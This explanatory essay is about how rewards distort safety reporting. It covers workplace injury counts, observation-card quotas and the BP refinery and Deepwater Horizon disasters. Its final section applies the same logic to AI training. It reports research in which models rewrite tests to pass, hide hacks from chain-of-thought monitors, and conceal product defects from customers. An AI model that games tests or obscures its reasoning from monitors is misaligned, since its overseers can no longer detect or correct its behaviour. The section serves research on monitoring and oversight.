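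The researchers also recorded signs of care, such as testing equipment or acting as a lookout for a colleague, and found no difference between the enforced and banned periods. However, they could not have detected an improvement in either of these behaviours, because they grouped the number of sightings into broad bands and both behaviours were already in the highest band, more than 50 sightings, when the site had banned the cards. They did not measure injuries, which would have been too rare on one site for a count to be very informative.

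During the ban, one crew filled in cards anyway before a risky, unfamiliar job to protect themselves from blame. Later, heavy pipes fell from a crane the crew was using, and the site's managers told them to complete a card for the same reason. Investigators look at these cards after an accident. Workers can therefore have a good reason to fill in a form that does nothing for their safety, and a manager who counts the forms will not distinguish it from one that does.

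### The case for quotas

Supporters mostly defend quotas as a way to start a habit. Weiss and Hughes, whose argument Bhattacharya summarises, suggest requiring a minimum number of observations until making them becomes habitual, then relaxing the quota. Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council agrees that a quota can help a new reporting programme, but warns that it may lower the quality of reports and that people may stop reporting once they have met it.

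The card trial offers a limited test of this argument. When the cards became optional, their number fell by more than 90 percent, so two weeks of enforcement did not create a strong habit. Workers still completed about twice as many cards as before the trial, though some of that increase may reflect more complete counting by the researchers. A longer period of enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

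*Incentives are the nuclear option* (Ludwig, 2012) describes a similar collapse, reported by a reader of the safety psychologist Timothy Ludwig's blog. The reader's site suspended a monthly lunch and prize draw for employees who took part in observations, and participation disappeared. But the site had also removed the section of the form where employees could request repairs, so they may have lost interest because the forms no longer got anything fixed.

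Other supporters point to sites with many reports and few injuries. Williamsen, a consultant at Caterpillar Safety Services, describes a power plant under construction in Louisiana where near-miss reports rose from one or two a month to about 230 a week. Managers posted each crew's count on noticeboards and rewarded the best crews with lunches, special parking and permission to leave five minutes early. They also encouraged workers to report any unsafe condition as a near miss, which alone would have raised the count. After 3.1 million hours of work, the site had a recordable injury rate of 0.68 and no injury that had caused anyone to miss a day of work.

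Those are good results, but they do not show that the reports caused them. A rate of 0.68 over 3.1 million hours means 10 or 11 recordable injuries. The site had none in its first million hours, so they all came later, at a rate of about 1. If reporting was still increasing then, the recorded injury rate rose along with near-miss reports. The later work may have been more dangerous, or workers may also have become more willing to report injuries. Without a comparable site that did not promote reporting, nobody can tell how many injuries the programme prevented.

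Henson (2013), in *Safety On A Drilling Rig*, reports a larger change on the Maersk Developer, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Its crew submitted 512 observation cards in November 2009 and 2,860 in December 2011. Recordable injuries fell from 10.93 per million hours in 2009 to 1.35 in 2012, or from about 2.2 to 0.3 per 200,000 hours. About two-thirds of the additional cards described something positive rather than a danger, so warnings increased much less than the total number of cards.

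The rig had also changed in other ways. It was new in 2009, and its crew had only begun to work together. It stopped drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Some of the crew left, and a well-connected driller recruited experienced replacements. Henson, a former employee of the rig's owner, credits its safety culture as a whole, not just the cards.

The same study shows how easily a reporting campaign can look more effective than it is. After five objects fell on the rig in January 2010, managers urged the crew to report anything that might fall. In February the crew reported 72 hazards and nothing fell. Securing the loose objects would certainly help, but managers tend to start campaigns after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better whatever they do.

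### Separating cause from selection

A well-run site may have many reports because its workers trust their managers, and few injuries because those managers maintain the equipment. A quota at a badly run site would then increase reports without improving maintenance. Most of this research compares sites that already differ, so it cannot show whether reporting itself reduces injuries.

An employer with enough sites could test whether a quota prevents incidents by choosing at random which sites get it first. Suppose the company in Bhattacharya's study had applied its higher hazard quota to 29 of its 58 ships a year before the rest. At the 2016 rate, each group would have had about 150 incidents that year. If the quota prevented 30 percent of them, the first group would have had about 105, a difference that chance would seldom produce among otherwise similar ships. Because ships vary in age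 and cargo, the company should also compare each ship with its own earlier record. It should pay most attention to incidents that a crew cannot hide, such as collisions and large spills, although these are rarer and it would take longer to record enough of them.

The company could use the same fleet to test whether quotas create a habit of reporting. After a year or two, it could lift the quota on half the ships, again chosen at random, and see whether their crews still sent in reports that led to a repair.

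## Telling a real fall in risk from a fall in reporting

If reported injuries fall after an employer introduces a bonus, the employer needs a second figure that the bonus is unlikely to have distorted. Deaths are the usual choice because they are very hard to hide. Hospital admissions, very expensive insurance claims and automatically recorded events, such as two planes passing too close together, can also work. If all the risks of the work have fallen, the second figure should fall too.

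### Checking the count against deaths

Suppose a country's builders report 20,000 injuries a year, and 100 builders die at work. After a campaign for injury-free sites, reported injuries halve to 10,000 but deaths stay at 100. If the campaign had halved every kind of danger, we would expect about 50 deaths, and there would almost never be 100 by chance. Serious cases also make up a larger share of the records than before, which we would expect if the campaign discouraged people from reporting minor injuries.

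If deaths track the danger of minor injuries, they can also show how many reports have gone missing:

change in reporting = change in reports ÷ change in deaths

Here the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 1, so builders are reporting half as large a share of their injuries as before. If deaths had fallen to 80, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, and part of the fall in reports would reflect a real fall in risk.

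A single company seldom has enough deaths for this. The table shows how often chance alone would mislead a company that knows its long-run average and looks at one year's deaths:

| Usual deaths per year | Chance of at least that many after danger halves | Chance of half that many or fewer with no change in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 41% |
| 4 | 14% | 24% |
| 10 | 3% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1% |

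Few companies have two or more deaths in a normal year, so researchers mostly make this comparison for whole industries or countries. A company can combine several years of data, but its equipment, contracts and workforce may change over that time.

### Recessions, accidents and deaths

Recorded workplace accidents tend to fall in recessions. Work may become safer because firms hire fewer beginners and stop demanding overtime, or workers who fear losing their jobs may not report injuries. *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) tested these explanations with records from 16 countries between 1975 and 2001.

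In their model, a worker who reports an accident receives something for it, such as time off to recover, but becomes more likely to lose the job when the firm next cuts staff. The worker reports the accident if

γ(α) > V_E − V_A

α is how badly the accident hurt the worker, and γ(α) is the compensation for it. V_E is the value of having the job with a clean record, and V_A is its value after reporting an accident. The difference between them grows when new jobs are scarce. A warehouse worker who strains his back badly has to report it in any year, but one who can still work through the pain may say nothing if unemployment is high.

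The results fit this model. When a country's unemployment rate doubled, its rate of non-fatal accidents fell by about 20 percent, after allowing for long-term trends. The rate of deaths fell by about 2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, so a real improvement in safety could explain up to about half of the fall in non-fatal accidents, but hardly all of it.

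Boone and van Ours also checked whether new hires or long hours could explain the pattern, but neither changes in employment nor average working hours had a significant effect on either kind of accident. Deaths rose when more people worked in manufacturing and construction, so the death figures were sensitive enough to reflect at least one real change in danger.

Unemployment benefits provide a further check. Workers who lose their jobs lose less income where benefits are generous, so they should be less afraid to report accidents. In countries with high benefits, a doubling of unemployment reduced recorded non-fatal accidents by about 10 percent, compared with 19 percent in countries with low benefits. Benefits don't make the work itself safer, so the gap suggests that fear of reporting explains part of the fall. However, countries with generous benefits may differ in other ways, such as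 how easily firms can dismiss people.

The workers' fears may be justified. In *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety*, Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011) followed individual workers and firms in Austria and found that people who reported an accident were more likely to be fired later. Workers were also less likely to report a moderate accident when dismissals at their firm looked likely. Firms may have dismissed some of the injured workers because their injuries had made them less productive, but their colleagues would have had the same reason not to report accidents.

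Comparing deaths with non-fatal accidents works best within one country over time, because countries count accidents differently. Finland recorded 74 deaths and 103,000 non-fatal accidents in 1990, while Ireland recorded 73 deaths in 1991 but only about 3,000 non-fatal accidents. Ireland counted accidents that kept people off work for at least four days and Finland counted those of at least three, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap. Finland's figures came from insurance records and Ireland's from reports to labour inspectors, so the gap may be due more to how accidents were recorded than to workers' willingness to report them.

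### Finnish building sites and American airlines

In some industries, deaths have risen while minor accidents fell. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found a statistically significant relationship of this kind in Finnish construction between 1977 and 1991. The death rate also rose as the volume of building work declined. They thought the best explanation was that different kinds of accident have different causes, but added that how people produce accident statistics must also affect the non-fatal figures.

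National figures from Statistics Finland, which cover all industries, show why both explanations are plausible:

| Year | Accidents at work | Deaths at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 125,409 | 173 |
| 1984 | 107,824 | 67 |
| 1990 | 102,664 | 106 |
| 1991 | 85,834 | 124 |

Between 1990 and 1991, as Finland entered a recession, reported accidents fell by 16 percent and deaths rose by 17 percent. We would expect this pattern if frightened workers stopped reporting accidents. But between 1976 and 1984, deaths fell by 61 percent and reported accidents by only 14 percent. A growing reluctance to report would have made reported accidents fall faster than deaths, so there must have been another cause, such as safety measures that mainly prevented fatal accidents. These figures are totals, not rates, so part of the fall in accidents in 1991 may reflect fewer people at work.

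Airlines show a similar mismatch. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines' rates of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996 with the risk of death for their passengers. They defined that risk as the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight:

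Q = V ÷ N

N is the number of flights, and V adds up the proportion of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills 20 of the 100 passengers on board adds 0.2 to V. If non-fatal events were a good guide to the risk of death, airlines with more of them should have had a higher Q. Instead, all the correlations were negative:

| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
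|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Underreporting is a poor explanation for this negative correlation. If dangerous airlines had been hiding events, the correlation should have been most negative for minor incidents, which are easiest to hide, but it was most negative for serious accidents.

Chance is a better explanation. The country's largest long-established airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers between 1987 and 1996. USAir passengers' risk of death was about five times that of the other airlines' passengers in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. With so few airlines and crashes, chance could hide even a fairly strong relationship. If the comparison covered ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.63 in either direction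 to be statistically significant.

Barnett and Wang concluded that non-fatal events don't help measure an airline's current safety, though they thought airlines should learn from every one. Their data support the narrower conclusion that nobody has shown that these counts predict deaths. Comparing airlines by deaths has since become even harder because deaths are rarer. A passenger's chance of dying on a flight anywhere in the world fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.4 million in 2018–2022, according to Barnett's later figures in MIT News.

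### When minor and serious accidents have different causes

A weak correlation between injuries and deaths is not enough to show that anyone is gaming the count. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between the two in construction, but separate causes could produce that result even if workers reported every injury. Suppose a builder stops cutting timber on site and has a crane lift in finished wall panels. Workers will cut their fingers less often, but a falling panel can kill someone. Reported injuries would fall and the risk of death might rise, even with honest reporting.

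This objection also applies to the study of recessions. Firms short of orders might cancel the jobs that cause sprains and keep the ones that cause deaths. The evidence on benefits makes this less likely, because such firms have no obvious reason to cancel fewer of the jobs that cause sprains in countries with generous benefits. Evidence of this kind is more persuasive than the comparison with deaths alone, since it concerns people's reasons for reporting rather than the danger of their work.

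### Estimating missed injuries from two lists

Researchers can also look directly for unreported injuries by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what proportion of a second catch is marked. If a quarter are marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

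Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, did this with injuries that cost American workers more than a few days' work between 1998 and 2001. One list came from the government's annual survey of employers, which relies on their injury logs, and the other from claims for workers' compensation. In Minnesota, the survey had 117,154 injuries, the claims had 112,251, and 75,916 were on both lists. The survey had therefore caught 68 percent of the injuries in the claims. If it caught the same share of all injuries, the true total was

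117,154 × 112,251 ÷ 75,916 ≈ 173,000

The survey and the compensation system each missed about a third of these injuries, and about 20,000 were recorded in neither.

The survey's coverage varied widely between states. By the same simple calculation, it caught 75 percent of injuries in West Virginia but only 52 percent in Washington. If work in the two states had been equally dangerous, work in West Virginia would have appeared over 40 percent more dangerous because employers there reported a larger share of injuries.

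All these estimates assume that being on one list makes an injury no more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here. The same manager may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker never mentions will seldom reach either list. The number missing from both lists is

odds ratio × injuries only on the first list × injuries only on the second ÷ injuries on both

The odds ratio is 1 if the lists are independent, and higher if an injury on one list is more likely to be on the other. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases the estimated number of Minnesota injuries missing from both lists from about 20,000 to 99,000, and the estimated total from 173,000 to 252,000. When Boden and Ozonoff allowed for differences between industries, workers and types of injury, the same change lowered the estimated share of Minnesota's injuries that reached at least one list from 87 percent to 67 percent.

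Two lists alone are not enough to estimate the odds ratio, so it has to be assumed. Boden's later analysis of Californian records, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, varied several assumptions and found that this one mattered most. Even if the lists were independent, the survey caught only 42 to 49 percent of injuries that kept people from their normal work for at least four days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* notes that estimates of the survey's undercount range from 20 to 70 percent, depending on the method and state, while other research has concluded that the problem is small.

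Capture-recapture is least reliable where a bonus is most likely to keep workers from reporting injuries. An employee who hides a sprain to save the crew's prize will probably not claim compensation for it either, so the injury is missing from both lists. The method is better at detecting injuries that workers reported but employers left out of their logs. To find injuries that workers hid, researchers need a list that doesn't pass through the employer, such as answers to a household survey. Boone and van Ours had no such survey, but they predicted that accidents reported in one would not fall in recessions.

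### Good injury figures before two disasters

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). In July 2004, managers had told a visiting BP executive that the refinery's recordable injury rate was its best ever, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) shows that other figures were getting worse. Losses of containment, in which oil, gas or other substances escape from the equipment meant to hold them, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

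The refinery also had a growing backlog of process safety work, which aims to prevent leaks, fires and explosions. Staff completed 95 percent of the required tasks in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004, when the target was 90 percent. The manager responsible for process safety said the rate had dropped since 2003, when the refinery stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

In late 2004, the refinery's leader hired the Telos Group to survey 1,080 employees and interview 112. The consultants reported that workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophes. Managers were judged on injuries that happened during their tenure, but the consequences of neglecting equipment might not appear until someone else had taken over. The refinery's leader accepted the findings. Yet six days before the explosion, he told supervisors that 2005 might be the best year ever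 for safety, and that their efforts had helped persuade a BP vice-president to raise the site's bonus scores.

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, had flown executives out that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that made anyone miss a day's work.

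Transocean based 70 percent of its senior managers' bonuses on financial results, 20 percent on safety and 10 percent on the construction of new rigs, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The safety part had three measures: the recordable injury rate, a score for how badly each incident could have hurt someone, and the number of dropped objects that could have caused a serious injury or death. None of the three dealt specifically with the risk of losing control of a well.

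In 2010, Transocean's recordable injury rate was 0.74. Its bonus formula awarded 115 percent of the target payment for safety, and the company called 2010 its best year in safety. Because people had died that year, the board's pay committee set the injury-rate portion to zero, which reduced the safety payment to 67.4 percent of its target. If safety still made up 20 percent of the bonus, as it had the year before, this cost managers less than a tenth of their total target bonus. After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

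Eleven deaths barely affect the injury rate of a large company. If its employees work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.74 means 148 recordable injuries. Eleven deaths, each counted as one injury, add only 0.055 to the rate.

Transocean's president, Steven Newman, had seen part of the problem by September 2009, when he told colleagues that the company's supposed early-warning measures were just different ways of counting incidents. He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He expected them to say none, and he could then ask how they knew.

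That December, oil and gas flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, in a near miss that resembled the later disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). The details of that one event would have been more useful to the Deepwater Horizon's crew than any change in the number of minor injuries.

### Hidden injuries or the wrong measure

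Injury rates before these disasters may have been low because workers were hiding injuries, or the rates may have been fairly accurate but a poor measure of the danger of an explosion. There are signs that workers hid injuries at both companies. Many employees at Texas City told the Telos consultants that they had felt blamed for getting hurt, and workers on the Deepwater Horizon had admitted to entering false data in its observation system.

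But better injury reporting would probably not have prevented either explosion. If workers at Texas City had hidden half their injuries, an honest count would have been twice as high, and managers might have responded by enforcing the rules on ladders and seat belts more strictly. In 2004 they were already responding to serious accidents, including leaks and fires, by stressing compliance with work rules. The count of containment losses, which was more relevant and didn't depend on workers admitting anything, had risen by half. Managers had this warning but gave more weight to the injury count.

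The fall in completed process safety tasks fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people neglect work that no longer earns a reward, better than it fits an explanation based on hidden injuries. But the evidence comes from only one refinery, which was also under pressure to cut costs and kept changing its leaders. Putting the tasks back into the bonus could have tempted staff to mark them complete without doing them properly.

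OSHA also relied on injury rates, focusing its inspections on workplaces where they were high. Investigators found that this had reduced its attention to rare catastrophes, the Arizona Daily Star reported. A refinery with few recorded injuries would not have been an obvious priority, even if it had many leaks.

These two cases cannot show how often a good injury rate precedes a disaster. Investigators study plants that have exploded, but many plants with equally good injury rates never explode. To find out whether containment losses are a better warning, researchers would have to follow many refineries, including those that had no disaster, and see which figures worsened before the disasters.

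### Designs that can separate the explanations

If minor injuries fall while serious ones stay level, an employer can look for evidence that would differ depending on the reason:

| Evidence | If workers are hiding minor injuries | If minor injuries really fell but serious ones have other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries in a confidential survey | Stay level | Fall |
| Share of surveyed injuries that also appear in the company's log | Falls | Stays level |
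| Reported injuries just after the bonus ends | Jump | Change little at first |

The last comparison is most useful when the incentive changes suddenly and the work stays the same. Network Rail's reminder to managers in 2010 was also a sudden change, but it affected how managers classified injuries rather than whether workers reported them. An employer that ends a bonus should still compare its sites with others, in case a busy season or a new contract begins at the same time.

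A comparison with serious injuries is also more convincing if it covers only one kind of accident. Suppose an employer introduces a bonus at 20 building sites, chosen at random from 40, and counts only injuries from falls:

| | Reported minor injuries, before and after | Hospital admissions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the bonus | 400, then 200 | 60, then 57 |
| Other sites | 400, then 380 | 60, then 58 |

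If the bonus had halved all falls, hospitals would have admitted about 30 workers from the first group instead of 57. Chance could hardly explain the difference. The sites might have prevented trips over cables without preventing falls from roofs, though minor and serious falls are more likely to share causes than cut fingers and explosions are. A confidential survey at all 40 sites could settle this by asking workers about every fall that hurt them, including those they did not report.

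The employer would also need admission figures that the bonus could not distort. A roofer who breaks an ankle at work may tell the hospital it happened at home, so researchers should count every admission for a fall among workers at both groups of sites, wherever the patient said the fall happened.

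## Penalising what an AI model writes in its reasoning

An AI model that is about to cheat often says so in its written reasoning. Developers can count these admissions and can also penalise them during training. The penalty may stop the cheating or only the admissions, just as a prize for a crew's low injury count can stop a roofer from reporting a sprain.

### What the penalty favours

Suppose that in reinforcement learning a model earns 10 points when its program passes a set of tests. An honest repair passes 40 percent of the time, so it averages 4 points, while rewriting the tests so that they always pass earns all 10. The developer then adds a detector that reads the reasoning and takes away 8 points whenever it finds a plan to cheat:

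| Attempt | Average score before | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 4 | 4 |
| Hack that the reasoning mentions | 10 | 2 |
| Hack that the reasoning does not mention | 10 | 10 |

With the penalty, a hack that the model mentions in its reasoning scores worse than honest work, but a hack it doesn't mention still scores best. Raising the penalty from 8 points to 50 would change only the middle row. Better tests would help more, because a hack that fails the tests earns no points whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

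Training can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. If the model states its plan in its reasoning before nearly all of its hacks, the penalty may favour honest repairs at first, and the developer will see both hacks and mentions of hacking fall. Once the model produces a few hacks without mentioning them, each earns the full 10 points, and training makes such hacks more likely.

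Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this danger in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that reading a model's reasoning can make misbehaviour much easier to catch. But according to the summary in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), training a model directly against a detector that reads its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while revealing less in its reasoning.

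Anwar and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the tests it could see and for evading a detector that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked. The researchers studied a version that they chose because it cheated often and hid it well. In that version, 86.3 percent of programs were hacks. The detector flagged only 1.4 percent of the hacks and 2.9 percent of the other programs, so it had become slightly more likely to flag a program that was not a hack. This result therefore shows how severe the problem can get, but not how often it will get that severe.

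### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google found a milder form of the same problem in its own records. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
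|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought that the penalty was working very well.

Suppose there were 100 hacks in a sample at the start of training, and that hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the associated features:

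| | All hacks | Mentioned in the reasoning | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| End | 126 | 80 | 46 |

Open hacks fall by a tenth, but total hacks rise by a quarter and silent hacks quadruple. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 26 percent figure refers to features that tend to accompany hacks, and a solution can have such a feature without being a hack.

The previous section's method for checking injury reports against deaths works here too. Open hacks changed by a factor of 0.9 and all hacks by a factor of 1.26, and 0.9 ÷ 1.26 is about 0.7. The share of hacks that the reasoning admitted therefore fell by about 30 percent, much less than the 61 percent fall in hacking-related terms. Perhaps the model used fewer of those terms even when its plan was still recognisable, or wrote less about hacks it considered but did not attempt. Either would make counting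 suspicious words a worse guide than counting the hacks that the reasoning admits.

Google also had a comparable run from after it stopped showing the reasoning to the scorer. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, because the passage Cheng quotes gives no figure for hacking in the comparison run, and models may find more flaws in their tests as training goes on, whether or not anyone penalises their reasoning. Google was also analysing an existing run rather than a planned experiment, so the two runs may have differed in other ways.

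### Accidental penalties in released models

Accidents of this kind have also affected models that the public uses. OpenAI adopted a policy against scoring a model's reasoning because its own research had shown that this could do harm. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI later built an automated system to look for breaches of the policy and found several. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster ones, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

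OpenAI showed its draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the evidence. OpenAI had compared scorers that could see the reasoning with scorers that could not, and found no measurable difference in the scores they gave. It had also tracked a general measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behaviour, which stayed fairly steady during the affected training. When OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, it found no effect on this measure.

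Redwood thought this ruled out a large effect but not a narrow one. Two scorers with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 percent of the time anyway, so the comparison could easily miss a 1 percent difference caused by seeing the reasoning.

The review also describes how a rare warning sign could disappear from a model's reasoning. The affected scorer judged 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the reasoning in 0.1 percent of those mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the scorer gave those attempts a lower score, training would have penalised the admission in 15 of every million attempts. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn not to mention the goal, while its reasoning on everything else stayed as informative as before and the general measure did not change.

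Whether so few penalties could have that effect depends on the total number of attempts, which OpenAI has not disclosed. In all but one of its separate experiments, OpenAI penalised reasoning in more samples than it had when training any of the affected models, and the properties it was tracking did not change. Redwood found this persuasive for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but noted that rare admissions might respond differently. It estimated a chance of perhaps 3 percent that training had suppressed signs of that kind. OpenAI's evidence reduced Redwood's added concern from the accident by about 80 percent.

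These results are compatible with Google's. Google's run penalised the same hacks that the researchers later counted, whereas OpenAI's scores seem to have depended little on the reasoning that the scorers could see. A weak pressure spread over many kinds of text may have little measurable effect.

Anthropic exposed more of its models' reasoning to scoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that gave the scoring process access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. The post, published before OpenAI found its own breaches, praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem.

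One of the post's authors guessed that Anthropic's models write out noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but did not think the accidents were the main reason. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which ordinary training scores, and they may not distinguish sharply between the answer and the separate reasoning.

### Penalties that reach only the answer

If that guess is right, a developer could change a model's reasoning without scoring it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns in one can spread to the other. Suppose a developer penalises a customer-service model for answers that mention a refund the company would rather not pay. The model may also stop mentioning the refund in its reasoning.

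A second pressure arises because the model writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning influences the answer. If the model doesn't mention the refund in its reasoning, it may be more likely to leave it out of the answer too. When such an attempt scores well, training reinforces all of it, including the reasoning.

There is some evidence that this happens. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less revealing, including on tasks it was not trained on. In its review of the OpenAI accidents, Redwood considers it very plausible that such spillover affects a model's reasoning more than the small amount of accidental scoring did. If so, a rule against scoring the reasoning would remove the most direct pressure on it but leave the larger pressure from training on outputs.

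Developers can also influence what a model writes in its reasoning by choosing between training runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who read the reasoning to find flaws in a training task, fix them and train again. Over many runs, this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less. Suppose one run produces a model that hacks 20 times in a test and mentions all 20 in its reasoning, and another produces a model that hacks 40 times and mentions 10. A developer who keeps the model with fewer admissions will keep the one that hacks more, even without penalising anything either model wrote in its reasoning. Similarly, a client who hires the contractor with the lowest recorded injury rate risks choosing one that underreports its injuries.

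### Restoring readable reasoning

A loss of this kind need not be permanent. Anwar and colleagues developed an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model does next. For each problem the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and output, and each piece of reasoning earns

score = [log P(output | own reasoning) − log(average of P(output | reasoning) over all attempts)] ÷ length of output

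P(output | reasoning) is the probability that the model gives to an output after a given piece of reasoning. Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output did not depend on the reasoning, its probability would be the same in all four cases and the score would be zero.

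This training does not use a detector or any labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular detector to learn to evade. It ignores differences among the top quarter of scores in order to concentrate on the least informative reasoning. Another term penalises the model for changing what it does after a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, a model could raise its score by giving familiar words new meanings that only it could use.

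The researchers tried this on the programming model that had learned to evade the detector:

| Model | Programs that were hacks | Correct programs | Hacks flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Extra training without the further term | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 programs, the original model would produce 863 hacks, and the detector would flag 12 of them. After training with the full method, the model would produce 266 hacks, and the detector would flag about 99. A developer who counted only the flags would see an eightfold rise and might conclude that the training had gone badly wrong, even though total hacks had fallen by more than two-thirds and undetected hacks from about 850 to fewer than 170. Near-miss reports can mislead managers in the same way.

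Leaving out the further term produced even fewer hacks, but also fewer than half as many correct programs as the full method. Most of that model's programs were neither hacks nor correct, and the detector wrongly flagged a fifth of the programs that were not hacks.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish between a model that reveals a strategy it was already using and one that switches to a different strategy. The rise in correct programs came mostly from switching. After the extra training, the model more often wrote the kind of reasoning that had already led it to working code. Fewer hacks is a good result, but an investigator could not learn from the extra training what the earlier model had been concealing.

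In another test, a customer-support model had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. Some of the documents described a detector and the threat of shutdown. Nobody had penalised the model's reasoning. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6 percent of the time, and a detector caught 39.5 percent of the denials. After the full method was applied, the model denied defects 24.5 percent of the time, and the detector caught 93.1 percent of the denials. In 1,000 conversations about defective products, undetected denials would fall from about 336 to about 17.

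The method worked less well when a penalty on length had made the reasoning harder to read. Developers reward shorter reasoning because it costs less to produce, but it can leave out steps that a reader needs. On a set of difficult science questions, the extra training restored 56 percent of the lost readability, as judged by another AI model, while keeping 80 percent of the saving in length. On a set of mathematics problems, it restored only 24 percent of the lost readability and kept 73 percent of the saving.

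The researchers also tried the method on models with undamaged reasoning. In one test, a detector's accuracy at predicting whether a model would answer a harmful request safely rose from 61.3 percent before the method to 66.1 percent after it. This measure weights safe and unsafe answers equally, and guessing would score 50 percent. The model's behaviour did not improve, as unsafe answers went from 21.9 to 22.8 percent. In the two other tests of this kind, detection improved and unsafe answers became less common.

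Most of this evidence comes from models that the researchers had damaged on purpose. Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works on problems that arise on their own in stronger models, or that the improvement would last if the models were put back under the pressure that caused the damage. The obvious alternative, rewarding a model when a detector reads it correctly, produced only limited and inconsistent gains in earlier work they cite.

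### Models that need to write less

Admissions can also become rarer without any penalty. A model has to write out its reasoning only when it cannot do the whole task in its internal computation, and newer models can do more of their reasoning internally. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that models perform better without written reasoning when their base models have lower perplexity. The base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, and a perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved performance without written reasoning.

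draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning. Developers have every reason to keep lowering perplexity, since it makes models more capable. The change is therefore likely to continue even if every developer stops penalising reasoning.

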